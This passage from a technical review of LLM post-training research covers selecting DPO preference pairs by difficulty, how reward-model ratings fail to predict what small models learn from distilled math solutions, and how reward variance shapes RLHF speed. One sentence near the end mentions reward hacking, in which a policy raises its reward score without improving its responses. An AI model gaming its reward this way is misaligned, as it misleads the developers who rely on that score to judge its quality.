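This takes six models, and each pair gets its score from the three that did not train on it. A validation loss above 0.693 means that training on other pairs moved the model towards the rejected response. Such a pair conflicts with what the model learned from the others, perhaps because it is subtle or its label is wrong.

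Four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, were each trained on ten different subsets of the data, for a total of 40 training runs. Ranking 300 test pairs by learned step gave a similar order across models and subsets.

The paper also reports four correlations of 0.92 to 0.93 between the average learned step and the average validation loss, each within a single model. These show that the measure requiring less compute is a good substitute for the other, but they don't measure agreement between models. The evidence for that agreement is the similar order across the 40 runs.

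### Training without the hardest pairs

Gao and colleagues tested how hard pairs affect four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs built from language-model ratings, and Argilla-7k, a smaller set with a reputation for higher quality. They compared training on all the pairs in random order, all the pairs from easy to hard, and only the easiest pairs in random order. The easiest pairs made up half of UltraFeedback and 60% of Argilla-7k.

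ArmoRM, a reward model, compared each model's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. On both datasets, all four models did better when trained without the hard pairs. The easiest pairs worked about as well shuffled as sorted, so the improvement came mainly from leaving out the hard pairs.

The researchers turned this into a method called Selective DPO, which trains on the easiest pairs in order of difficulty. The table shows its results on AlpacaEval 2 after training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback. These scores come from the benchmark's own judging procedure, not from ArmoRM. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to prefer longer answers.

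| Target model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, Selective DPO | Length-controlled, DPO | Length-controlled, Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.5% | 25.3% | 18.2% | 24.9% |

The reported gains of 9 to 16% are differences in win rate, in percentage points. With length control, they fall to 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer responses, which explains part of its success. They also took the DPO results from an earlier paper, so differences in setup could account for some of the gap. In their ArmoRM experiments, however, they trained on the selected data with a learning rate they had tuned for ordinary DPO, and the selection still helped.

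Dropping hard pairs can also lower accuracy on some tasks. Mistral's accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems was 30.4% after ordinary DPO but only 14.5% after Selective DPO. The researchers attribute this to the many hard pairs that involve mathematics and to the model often giving correct answers in a conversational style that the test did not accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised accuracy to 28.6%. The other three models had no comparable drop, although Llama 3 8B scored about 6 points lower than with ordinary DPO.

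### One ranking with different cut-offs

Gao and colleagues next looked for the best share of the data for models of different sizes. They sorted Argilla-7k from easy to hard and trained 3B, 7B and 14B Qwen2.5 models ten times each. They fitted a parabola to each model's win rates and took its peak as the best share, which was about 64% of the pairs for the 3B model, 71% for the 7B model and 81% for the 14B model.

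Suppose that all three models rank 7,000 pairs in exactly the same order. Their best selections would still differ, as the table shows.

| Model | Best share | Pairs kept | Pair ranked 4,700th | Pair ranked 5,300th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.7% | 4,459 | dropped | dropped |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% | 4,984 | kept | dropped |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 81.3% | 5,691 | kept | kept |

Training the 14B model on the 3B model's selection would leave out 1,232 useful pairs, more than a fifth of the larger model's best dataset. Training the 3B model on the 14B model's selection would include 1,232 pairs that were too hard for it. Both mistakes are possible even with a rank correlation of 1.

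The shares are less certain than their decimals suggest, because they depend on the shape of a fitted curve, one model family, one small dataset and one reward model as judge. If the three peaks were pure noise, they would still fall in order of model size one time in six. The trend is plausible, but the experiment doesn't justify extrapolating it to a model with 70 billion parameters.

Gao and colleagues also report that pairs the smaller models find easy are usually easy for the larger ones. They define "easy" by each model's own cut-off, which makes some agreement inevitable. By this definition, 81% of all pairs are easy for the 14B model, so about 81% of the 3B model's easy pairs would also be easy for the 14B model even if the two rankings were unrelated.

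Training a 7B model on preference pairs ordered by a 3B model is a more direct test of transfer. The 3B model's ordering gave a moderate benefit, slightly less than the 7B model's own ordering did. Most of the useful information seems to carry over, but the test covered only one combination of scoring and target models. It also doesn't show how well a 3B model's ranking would work for a target many times its size.

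Saving computation is a practical reason to accept a slightly worse ranking. Training six models on half the data each takes as much computation as three full training runs. Scoring with a 3B model instead of a 7B model would cut that computation by more than half. The developer would still need to choose the cut-off by training the target model on several shares of the data.

### Why hard pairs might do harm

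Gao and colleagues argue that the hardest pairs exceed a model's capacity. They ran three further tests with Mistral 7B on Argilla-7k to rule out other explanations. First, they swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the hardest 40% of pairs. If most of those labels had been wrong, the swap would have corrected more labels than it spoiled, but performance still fell when training reached these pairs. Mixing random pairs into every batch didn't help, which counts against the idea that the model was forgetting the easy pairs. Changing the learning rate didn't help either.

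The label test cannot rule out a substantial minority of errors. If 30% of the hard pairs were mislabelled, swapping the labels on all the hard pairs would leave 70% mislabelled. The researchers' examples suggest that errors are common among the very hardest pairs. In one of the three hardest, the prompt asks for punctuation in a short text. The rejected response adds it, while the preferred one goes on to describe the scenery of the Pacific coast. Pairs near the cut-off had correct labels but involved long addition or translation from Japanese to Filipino. A larger model might learn more from the translation pair, but there is no reason to expect its size to help it benefit from the punctuation pair.

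The training method could also be responsible. DPO rewards a wider margin between the preferred and rejected responses, and a model can widen it while making both less likely. If the log-probability of the preferred response falls by 5 and that of the rejected response falls by 10, the loss still improves. This effect, called likelihood displacement, tends to occur when the two responses are similar. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses DPO on the easier pairs, then supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses from the hardest ones.

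The researchers defined difficulty by the gap between the two responses' original ratings and applied fine-tuning to about 7,400 UltraFeedback pairs. Llama 3 8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO. Fine-tuning on the hard pairs gave a notably higher length-controlled win rate than dropping them, and lowered the ordinary win rate only slightly. But when the researchers moved half the dataset from DPO to fine-tuning, the ordinary win rate fell to 2.6%, below the model's 10.2% before preference training. A pair that is too hard for DPO can still be useful, so a cut-off found with DPO may be wrong for another training method.

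Another possibility is that difficulty scores partly measure the quality of the preferred response. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found that this quality has the most influence on DPO's results, which fits the examples from Argilla-7k. The preferred responses in the easiest pairs were clear and concise, while those in the hardest were often wordy. Pang and colleagues found little difference between 2,000 pairs of good responses and 2,000 pairs of poor ones. However, the two responses in each pair had identical ratings, so this experiment is weak evidence about pairs with a clear preference.

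### Later tests of the claim

Pang and colleagues confirmed the basic effect with their rating-based measure. They divided UltraFeedback into three levels of difficulty and trained Llama 3 8B on 5,000 pairs from each. Win rates fell as the pairs got harder. When they reran Selective DPO with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the results on AlpacaEval 2 were mixed.

| Model and dataset | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, Selective DPO | Length-controlled, DPO | Length-controlled, Selective DPO |
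|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | 16.8% | 30.4% | 9.4% | 8.9% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 4.7% | 5.5% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, UltraFeedback | 3.6% | 5.6% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, Argilla-7k | 12.2% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 20.3% | 1.1% | 19.5% | 3.3% |

On UltraFeedback, Llama 3 8B's large gain disappeared with length control, so longer answers may account for most of it. Mistral, which gained the most in the original paper, gained less than a point here. The result for Llama 3 8B Instruct, a version that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, is so low that a failed training run seems more likely than harmful data. Even without that result, these results support Selective DPO much less strongly than the original ones did.

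*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) recommends the opposite selection. The researchers scored pairs with a preference-trained Llama 3 model and kept the hardest 10%, those with the smallest margins. They used DPO to train Tulu 3 8B, a model built on Llama 3.1, on these pairs. Across four datasets, its length-controlled win rate was 17.9 to 20.6%, 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than with a random 10%. Each difference could be due to chance on a benchmark of 805 prompts, but all four favour the hard pairs. The hard pairs also beat or nearly matched the full dataset in all four cases.

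The argument for selecting pairs with small margins is that they produce large updates. The size of a DPO update is proportional to σ(−m), where m is the margin. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and only 0.12 at a margin of 2. But a larger update is not necessarily better. At a margin of −2, the factor is 0.88, so a mislabelled pair can have a particularly strong effect. The method first selects pairs with negative margins, where the scoring model favours the rejected response.

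The two papers contradict each other less directly than their conclusions suggest. Qi and colleagues kept a tenth of the data, while Gao and colleagues kept at least half and found that selecting too few easy pairs also hurt. A baseline that Qi and colleagues attribute to Gao's group usually did worse than random selection for DPO. But they describe this baseline as choosing pairs by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty rather than ranking them by validation loss. The two papers also used different starting and scoring models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of difficulty.

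In the same paper, Qi and colleagues used models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Tulu 3 lines to select a tenth of a dataset, then trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on each selection. These reward models scored 74.9 to 75.9% on a standard benchmark, compared with 71.9% for one trained on a random tenth. The researchers infer that the difficulty ranking is consistent across models, but they report only the reward models' accuracy, which shows that the selected data are useful but doesn't show that the scoring models chose the same pairs.

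Other evidence favours pairs of medium difficulty. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, divided 5,000 pairs into three groups by influence and continued training two models, each with about a billion parameters or fewer, on each group. Training on the low-influence group raised the loss on test pairs. The high-influence group lowered it at first but then caused overfitting, while the middle group lowered it steadily. Influence correlated positively with the DPO margin, so selecting the middle group tends to discard both very hard and very easy pairs.

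For larger models, Zhang and colleagues approximated influence with two scores that take less compute, and kept pairs in the middle range of both. After training on these pairs, Llama 3.1 8B won 87.1% of its AlpacaEval comparisons with its starting model, compared with 75.9% after training on a random selection of the same size and 61.2% after training on the discarded pairs. The selection also helped with SLiC, another way of training directly on preference pairs, so the benefit isn't limited to DPO.

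Selections overlapped more between models from the same family than between models from different families, so a ranking's usefulness may depend on family as well as size. The share of data to keep was also tuned for each model. It was 56%, 52% and 64% for Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, and 64% for both 8-billion-parameter models. Unlike Gao's figures, these don't rise steadily with size, but the two methods are not directly comparable because this one also removes easy pairs.

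Results are also mixed for models that process images. *Learning More from Less* (2026), a study of chart understanding, reports better results after dropping pairs whose charts differ too subtly. In *DA-DPO* (2026), easy pairs caused overfitting, and giving them less weight worked better than removing them. Removing the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of pairs brought no consistent improvement. It therefore isn't safe to assume that discarding the easiest or the hardest pairs will always help.

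The best difficulty cut-off can also change as a single model trains. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each prompt several times and learns little if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) used past results to choose mathematics prompts and then checked them against the current model. Most of the prompts rejected by this check had become relatively easy, so even a model's own earlier scores did not reliably predict which prompts it could still learn from.

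## High reward scores and what a small model learns from them

Developers often train small models on solutions written by larger ones and use a reward model to pick the best solutions. The reward model sees only the problem and the solution, so its score can't reflect which model will train on it. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, tested whether highly rated mathematics solutions make better training data for small models. The ratings put four datasets in exactly the wrong order with one training method and were almost unrelated to the results with another.

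### Four sets of solutions to the same problems

The researchers had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, attempt 100,000 problems from the public NuminaMath collection eight times each. It solved about 34,000 of them at least once, and the researchers kept one correct solution for each. They compared four sets of solutions to these problems:

- the small model's own solutions, after GPT-5.2 had removed stray text and discarded the worst ones
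- the same solutions after GPT-5.2 had repaired errors and unclear steps, with instructions to change as little as possible
- the solutions that came with NuminaMath
- solutions that GPT-5.2 wrote from scratch

They trained the small model on each set and averaged its accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. The reward scores in the table come from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen reward model, and the perplexities come from the small model before training.

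| Solutions | Reward score | Perplexity | Accuracy, dynamic fine-tuning | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model's own | 1.47 | 1.52 | 37.06 | 22.74 |
| Own, repaired by GPT-5.2 | 1.70 | 1.85 | 34.06 | 19.60 |
| NuminaMath | 1.78 | 1.89 | 31.28 | 16.72 |
| GPT-5.2 from scratch | 1.88 | 2.69 | 30.02 | 23.26 |

Under dynamic fine-tuning, accuracy falls as the reward score rises, with a rank correlation of −1. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the correlation is 0.2, and the highest-rated solutions gave the best result by half a point. According to the paper's abstract, data from the stronger model consistently did worse, but this is true only under dynamic fine-tuning.

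Using the same problems throughout keeps the comparison fair in one respect, but it removes an advantage of strong teachers. About two-thirds of the original problems were excluded because the small model never solved them or its solutions failed the filter. GPT-5.2 could presumably have solved many of these, and the experiment doesn't test whether those solutions would have helped the small model.

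### How dynamic fine-tuning changes the comparison

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, introduced dynamic fine-tuning to fix what they saw as a flaw in the ordinary method. If p is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the training solution, the two losses for that token are:

ordinary loss = −log p

dynamic loss = −w log p, where w = p

The weight w equals the current value of p, but the training step treats it as a constant. Each update raises the correct token's score relative to the alternatives, with a strength of 1 − p in ordinary fine-tuning and p(1 − p) in the dynamic version.

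| Probability of the token | Push, ordinary | Push, dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

Ordinary fine-tuning pushes about ten times harder on the unlikely token than on the likely one, while dynamic fine-tuning pushes about nine times harder on the likely one. Wu and colleagues argue that large pushes on unlikely tokens make training unstable and lead the model to memorise particular wordings. Training on 100,000 NuminaMath solutions raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score from 15.9 to 18.0 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 31.6 with dynamic fine-tuning.

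Qian and colleagues used both ordinary and dynamic fine-tuning to check that their finding didn't depend on the training objective. But dynamic fine-tuning isn't a neutral test, because the target model learns least from tokens to which it assigns low probability, and solutions by other models contain more of those tokens. Switching from ordinary to dynamic fine-tuning added 14 to 15 points with three of the datasets. It added only 7 with the solutions that GPT-5.2 wrote from scratch, which had by far the highest perplexity.

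The same pattern holds for all four target models in the study. The table compares training on the small model's solutions with training on GPT-5.2's.

| Target model | Ordinary, small model's | Ordinary, GPT-5.2's | Dynamic, small model's | Dynamic, GPT-5.2's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 22.74 | 23.26 | 37.06 | 30.02 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 31.46 | 29.16 | 44.96 | 36.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.92 | 2.38 | 5.54 | 4.00 |
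| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 7.50 | 10.54 | 19.14 | 16.66 |

The small model's solutions win all four comparisons under dynamic fine-tuning but only two under ordinary fine-tuning. The abstract says each target model generated its own solutions, but the description of the sampling mentions only the 1.5-billion-parameter model. If the other three models were also trained on that model's solutions, part of the result would concern data transferred between models.

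Some of these differences are small compared with the likely noise. The paper says that each figure averages 16 answers per problem, but for the two Qwen models, every score on AIME, a competition test with 30 problems, is a multiple of one-thirtieth, as it would be with one answer per problem. Scores on the 40-problem AMC test are likewise multiples of one-fortieth. With only one answer per problem, a five-test average would have a standard error of about 2 points. The half-point lead for GPT-5.2's solutions would then be too small to distinguish from noise, and the 3-point drop from GPT-5.2's repairs would be uncertain for the 1.5B model. The 7B model's 5.2-point drop from the repairs is less likely to be due to chance.

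The learning rate also affects how far the small model's own solutions beat the repaired ones. With a batch size of 256, they led by 3 points at the main learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ but by only 0.2 at 2 × 10⁻⁵. They led in all four settings the researchers tried.

Despite its bias towards familiar text, dynamic fine-tuning worked much better for three of these four targets, so a developer would have good reason to use it. Its advantage may not hold outside mathematics. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested an essentially equivalent loss on subjects that models know to different degrees. That loss clearly beat the ordinary one on mathematics, where the models already gave the training text an average probability of about 0.8. The two were nearly level on medical questions, where the average was about 0.5, and the ordinary loss won on puzzles made from text art, where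 the average was about 0.01. A ranking of datasets found with dynamic fine-tuning might therefore change on a subject that is new to the model.

### Repairing the logic without changing the style

Qian and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2's repairs improve the reasoning but also rewrite it in GPT-5.2's style, which is hard for the small model to learn. The average solution shrank from 413 to 335 tokens. The word "the" fell from 3.0% of tokens to 1.9%, while backslashes with no space before them, which are common in compact mathematical notation, rose from 2.4% to 5.9%.

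One of the paper's examples is a problem about the age of Anna, whose friend Kati is in high school. The small model set up the wrong equation, tried 13, 14, 15 and 16 for Kati's age, and reached the right answer, 25, by luck. GPT-5.2 corrected the equation but replaced the trial and error with a short argument about divisibility by 5. The example also shows that checking only final answers lets flawed reasoning into the training data.

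Accuracy falls steadily as perplexity rises under dynamic fine-tuning, which fits the explanation that an unfamiliar style is the main problem. But the solutions with the highest perplexity did best under ordinary fine-tuning. If style were the main problem, it should do the most harm under ordinary fine-tuning, which gives unlikely tokens their full weight. The dynamic results could instead mean that the model learns less from unlikely text under that method.

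To separate logic from style, the researchers tried style-aligned refinement, telling larger models to correct errors while imitating the small model's loose, spaced-out way of writing. GPT-5.2 produced one set of solutions this way, and Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct produced another. All accuracies in this table come from dynamic fine-tuning of the 1.5B model.

| Solutions | Reward score | Perplexity | Accuracy |
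|---|---|---|---|
| Small model's own, unrepaired | 1.47 | 1.52 | 37.06 |
| Standard repair by GPT-5.2 | 1.70 | 1.85 | 34.06 |
| Style-aligned repair by GPT-5.2 | 1.81 | 1.78 | 38.21 |
| Style-aligned repair by Qwen 72B | 1.37 | 1.46 | 39.12 |

The Qwen version gave the highest accuracy despite the lowest reward score. It differs from the standard repair in both the instructions and the model doing the repairing, so comparing the two can't separate the effects of these changes. The two GPT-5.2 versions allow a cleaner comparison because only the instructions changed, and accuracy rose by 4.2 points.

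It is less clear that a more familiar style caused that rise. Perplexity fell only from 1.85 to 1.78. GPT-5.2 rated the style-aligned version 4.07 out of 5 for faithfulness to the content of the original solutions, and the standard repair 4.26. The style-aligned solutions also contained thousands of phrases such as "Key elements", and the small model typically gave the opening "Key" a probability of about three in a million. Dynamic fine-tuning gives such tokens almost no weight, which may be why they did little damage. The gains over the unrepaired solutions, 1.2 and 2.1 points, are small enough to be due to chance. A test under ordinary fine-tuning would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report one.

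### Scores from other reward models

Two more reward models, a 27-billion-parameter one from Skywork and a 70-billion-parameter one from Nvidia's Nemotron line, also gave the small model's own solutions the lowest score of the original four sets, so the low rating is not specific to the Qwen reward model. But the three models' scores for the other sets differed. Nemotron rated the solutions GPT-5.2 wrote from scratch at 0.853, almost as low as the small model's at 0.850, while the Qwen reward model rated those GPT-5.2 solutions highest.

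The next table gives the rank correlation between each reward model's scores and accuracy under dynamic fine-tuning, first for the original four datasets and then with the two style-aligned datasets added.

| Reward model | Four datasets | Six datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 72B | −1.00 | −0.66 |
| Skywork 27B | −0.40 | −0.26 |
| Nemotron 70B | −0.20 | 0.20 |

With so few datasets, all of these correlations except the −1 could easily arise by chance, and even the −1, a perfect reversal of four items, would arise by chance one time in 24. The results suggest that reward scores are a poor guide to which solutions a small model will learn from, but they are much weaker evidence that a high score is a bad sign.

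### Choosing the response that fits the model

If the fit between data and learner matters, the target model can help to choose its own training data. GRAPE, a method that Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) present in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, works in three steps:

1. For each instruction, collect responses from several models or existing datasets.
2. Calculate how probable the target model finds each response before training.
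3. Keep the most probable response and fine-tune in the ordinary way.

Later researchers who use GRAPE divide a response's total log-probability by its number of tokens. Otherwise, short responses have an unfair advantage. A 10-token response with a probability of 0.8 per token has a total probability of 0.11, while a 30-token response with 0.9 per token has a total of 0.04.

Zhang and colleagues first tested GRAPE on about 80,800 coding, mathematics and logic tasks. They added roughly ten responses per task from six larger models and removed those with wrong answers. The table shows average accuracy after training on GRAPE's choices, on responses from Llama 3.1 405B (the strongest of the six), and on a random selection three times as large.

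| Target model | GRAPE | Llama 3.1 405B's responses | Random, three times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.3 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.5 | 38.8 | 31.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.1 | 18.9 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.7 | 42.9 | 39.4 |

A second experiment adds a more useful baseline, a random selection of the same size. On 350,400 instructions from the training data of Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 35.9 when trained on the responses GRAPE chose, 32.8 on random responses, and 30.8 on what appear to be the least probable ones. The ranking was the same for Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. All of these results come from ordinary fine-tuning, unlike those of Qian and colleagues, so a good fit can help even when the training method doesn't favour familiar text.

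GRAPE has to score every response again for each new target model. Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (*Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, 2026) tested whether another model's probabilities could be used instead. They saved the solutions that 4- and 8-billion-parameter teacher models wrote during reinforcement learning, along with the probabilities the teachers assigned to them. Then they trained students of 1.2 to 4 billion parameters on one correct solution per problem.

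Students trained on the solutions to which the teacher assigned the highest probability scored an average of 1.5 points higher on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, than students trained on random correct solutions. Choosing by the student's own probabilities, as GRAPE does, added about another point on MATH500 but gave no benefit on coding. A teacher's ranking can therefore keep much of its value when used to train a student. It worked less well for Gemma 2 2B, whose own ranking agreed least with the teacher's, which is consistent with the earlier evidence on model families. Each result comes from a single training run.

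### Familiar solutions with something to teach

Solutions can also be too familiar to the model being trained. Zhang and colleagues trained models on solutions from an already fine-tuned copy of the same base model, and average accuracy was much lower than with the original data (29.4 versus 36.8 for Llama 3.1 8B). They attribute this to a lack of variety. Qian and colleagues found the opposite under dynamic fine-tuning, but the experiments differ in the training method, the models and whether the copy that wrote the solutions had been fine-tuned first.

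Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, looked for a measure that rewards both familiarity and novelty. They trained five students, four from Qwen and one from Llama, on long solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems by each of 11 teachers. Their measure, the rank-surprisal ratio, is:

ratio = Σ min(rank, 100) / Σ (−log p)

Here p is the student's probability for each token, and rank is the token's place in the student's list of likely next tokens. A lower ratio is better. A token with a probability of 0.1 that ranks second adds 2 to the numerator and 2.3 to the denominator, a ratio of about 0.9. A predictable token with a probability of 0.9 has a ratio of about 9.5, and a very unlikely one with a probability of 0.001 and a rank of 60 has a ratio of about 8.7. The measure therefore favours text that the student wouldn't usually write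 but whose tokens still rank high in its list.

Across the 11 teachers, this ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' accuracy after training, ignoring the sign. The correlation was 0.49 for average probability, which is GRAPE's criterion, and 0.52 for quality ratings from a language model. The researchers developed the ratio on the same kind of data, and capping ranks at 50 instead of 100 lowers its correlation to 0.70, so it may work less well in other settings.

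They also used these measures to choose one of 33 solutions for each problem. Average accuracy across the five students was 44.0 with random choice, 45.1 with GRAPE's criterion, 48.5 with the quality ratings and 51.3 with the rank-surprisal ratio. Although the quality ratings were the same for every student, they beat GRAPE's criterion for four students and tied with it for the fifth. This is evidence against a general conflict between quality and usefulness, at least when the ratings are used to compare solutions to the same problem by several strong teachers.

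Researchers are still looking for better measures of fit. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) shows the student part of a correct solution and measures how often the student can finish it. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) uses the student's probabilities to choose among a teacher's correct solutions, much as GRAPE does.

### When stronger teachers help

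Other work has found that stronger teachers do produce better data. Qian and colleagues discuss the 2024 mathematics dataset OpenMathInstruct-2, whose paper reported that a strong teacher's solutions were better for training Llama 3.1 8B than the same number from a weaker model. They also cite a study in which weaker models were the better source for a fixed amount of compute, since they can write more solutions with it. In that study, stronger models sometimes did better when the number of solutions was equal.

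Their explanation is that OpenMathInstruct-2 put all its solutions into the same concise format and cleaned up dense arithmetic. This would have removed much of the difference in style and allowed the better reasoning to make a difference. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by reformatting GPT-5.2's solutions in the same way.

The training method is a simpler explanation. OpenMathInstruct-2 predates dynamic fine-tuning, and when Qian and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning, DeepSeek-Math 7B also scored higher with the stronger teacher, by 3 points.

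A teacher's strength is still an unreliable guide to how well its students will perform. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the teachers' accuracy had an average correlation of only 0.23 with the students' results. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 88.3% on the benchmarks and Qwen3 8B averaged 82.5%, but Qwen2.5 7B reached 40.7% after training on GPT-OSS-120B's solutions and 52.0% after training on Qwen3 8B's.

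All these comparisons measure accuracy straight after fine-tuning, but many developers then apply reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, which covers hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, reports that models with higher scores after fine-tuning sometimes ended up substantially worse after reinforcement learning than models that had skipped fine-tuning. Loss on held-out solutions and the chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts predicted the final result better than the score after fine-tuning did. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning should compare datasets on those measures as well as on accuracy.

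## One reward model used to train different language models

Many developers train a policy with someone else's published reward model, often one with a high benchmark score. The usual benchmarks measure how often a reward model prefers the best of several finished responses, and the score is the same whichever policy the model will train. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy very slowly. It also shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the policy being trained.

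### Accuracy and reward variance

The accuracy of a reward model on a prompt is the share of response pairs that it puts in the right order:

accuracy = pairs in the same order as under the true reward / all pairs

The true reward is the quality that developers want but can't measure directly. Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Reward variance measures that distance, and it depends on the policy as well as the reward model:

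variance = Σ π(y|x) · (r(x, y) − r̄(x))²

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy answers prompt x with response y, r is the reward model's score, and r̄ is the average score of the policy's responses. A response that the policy almost never generates adds almost nothing to the sum, even if its score is far from r̄.

Suppose a policy has two equally likely answers to a prompt, and one reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Each score is 0.4 away from the average of 0.5, so the variance is 0.16. Another reward model scores the same answers 0.52 and 0.48, which gives a variance of 0.0004. Both models score the better answer higher, so both have perfect accuracy.

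The two reward models train the policy at different speeds. Policy gradient methods, the standard way to do RLHF, make responses with above-average scores more likely. In the simplest kind of policy, the push on a response equals its probability times the difference between its score and the average. The better answer gets a push of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from the first reward model and 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 from the second, so learning starts 20 times more slowly with the second.

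Multiplying the second model's scores by 20 would fix this toy case. But in real training, each update relies on a few sampled responses. When the differences between scores are tiny, the estimated direction of the update can be mostly noise, and multiplying the scores amplifies that noise too. Razin and colleagues tried rescaling in preliminary experiments, and it didn't change their results.

### Three theorems about training speed

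Razin and colleagues prove three results, all of which assume a very small learning rate and exact gradients, calculated over every possible response instead of a sample.

The first result applies to any language model that writes one token at a time in the usual way. It sets a minimum on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. This minimum is proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts. If V falls from 0.16 to 0.0004, a factor of 400, the minimum time becomes about 7.4 times as long. This holds for both the true reward and the reward model's own score. High variance doesn't guarantee fast learning, because actual training can take longer than the minimum. The minimum also depends on how strongly the policy's outputs respond to changes in its parameters, and in principle that sensitivity could grow during training and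 offset a low variance.

The other two theorems assume a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible response. Unlike a real language model, such a policy can't apply what it learns about one response to similar ones.

The second theorem is that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, while some almost completely inaccurate one raises it quickly. The inaccurate model in the proof scores one excellent response much higher than everything else and can rank all other pairs of responses backwards. It works quickly only if the policy already writes the excellent response fairly often. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models are fast and others slow, so the theorem doesn't imply that accurate reward models are usually worse.

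The third theorem is the most relevant to transfer. For some pairs of reward models, the better teacher depends on the starting policy, even when the policies start with the same average true reward. Suppose responses A and B are both excellent. One reward model gives A a score of 1 and everything else −1, while the other does the same for B. The table shows the reward variance for two policies.

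| Reward model | Policy that writes A 30% of the time and B 0.01% | Policy that writes B 30% of the time and A 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only A | 0.84 | 0.0004 |
| Rewards only B | 0.0004 | 0.84 |

Each policy learns quickly from the reward model that gives a high score to the good response it already produces. The other reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy produces, so the policy has almost nothing to learn from. Published reward models are much less extreme than these and often agree with one another, so the theorem doesn't show how common such reversals are.

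### Reward models trained on the policy's own responses

To test the link between variance and speed, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for one policy, Pythia 2.8B. The reward models differed in the share of training prompts whose preference pairs came from the policy. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback and contained responses written by other models. A separate reward model stood in for human judgement and supplied the true reward.

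A sixth reward model had perfect accuracy and low variance. It was the true reward with its scores divided by 1,000 on half the prompts, which preserves the ranking of responses to each prompt.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
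| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect accuracy, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers first put all the scores on a common scale, with a total variance of about 1 across 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. A reward variance of 0.630 therefore means that roughly 63% of the variation is between responses to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts, so the policy can't use it to learn which response to prefer.

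The perfectly accurate model with low variance raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. This is a fair but artificial demonstration of the theorem, because shrinking half the scores comes close to removing half the prompts. More surprisingly, training with an imperfect reward model worked better than training with the true reward in the first couple of epochs. The advantage didn't last, because with longer training with the imperfect model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall due to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without improving its responses.

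Across the six reward models, reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. These correlations are negative largely because of the artificial model, which had perfect accuracy but led to slow learning. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

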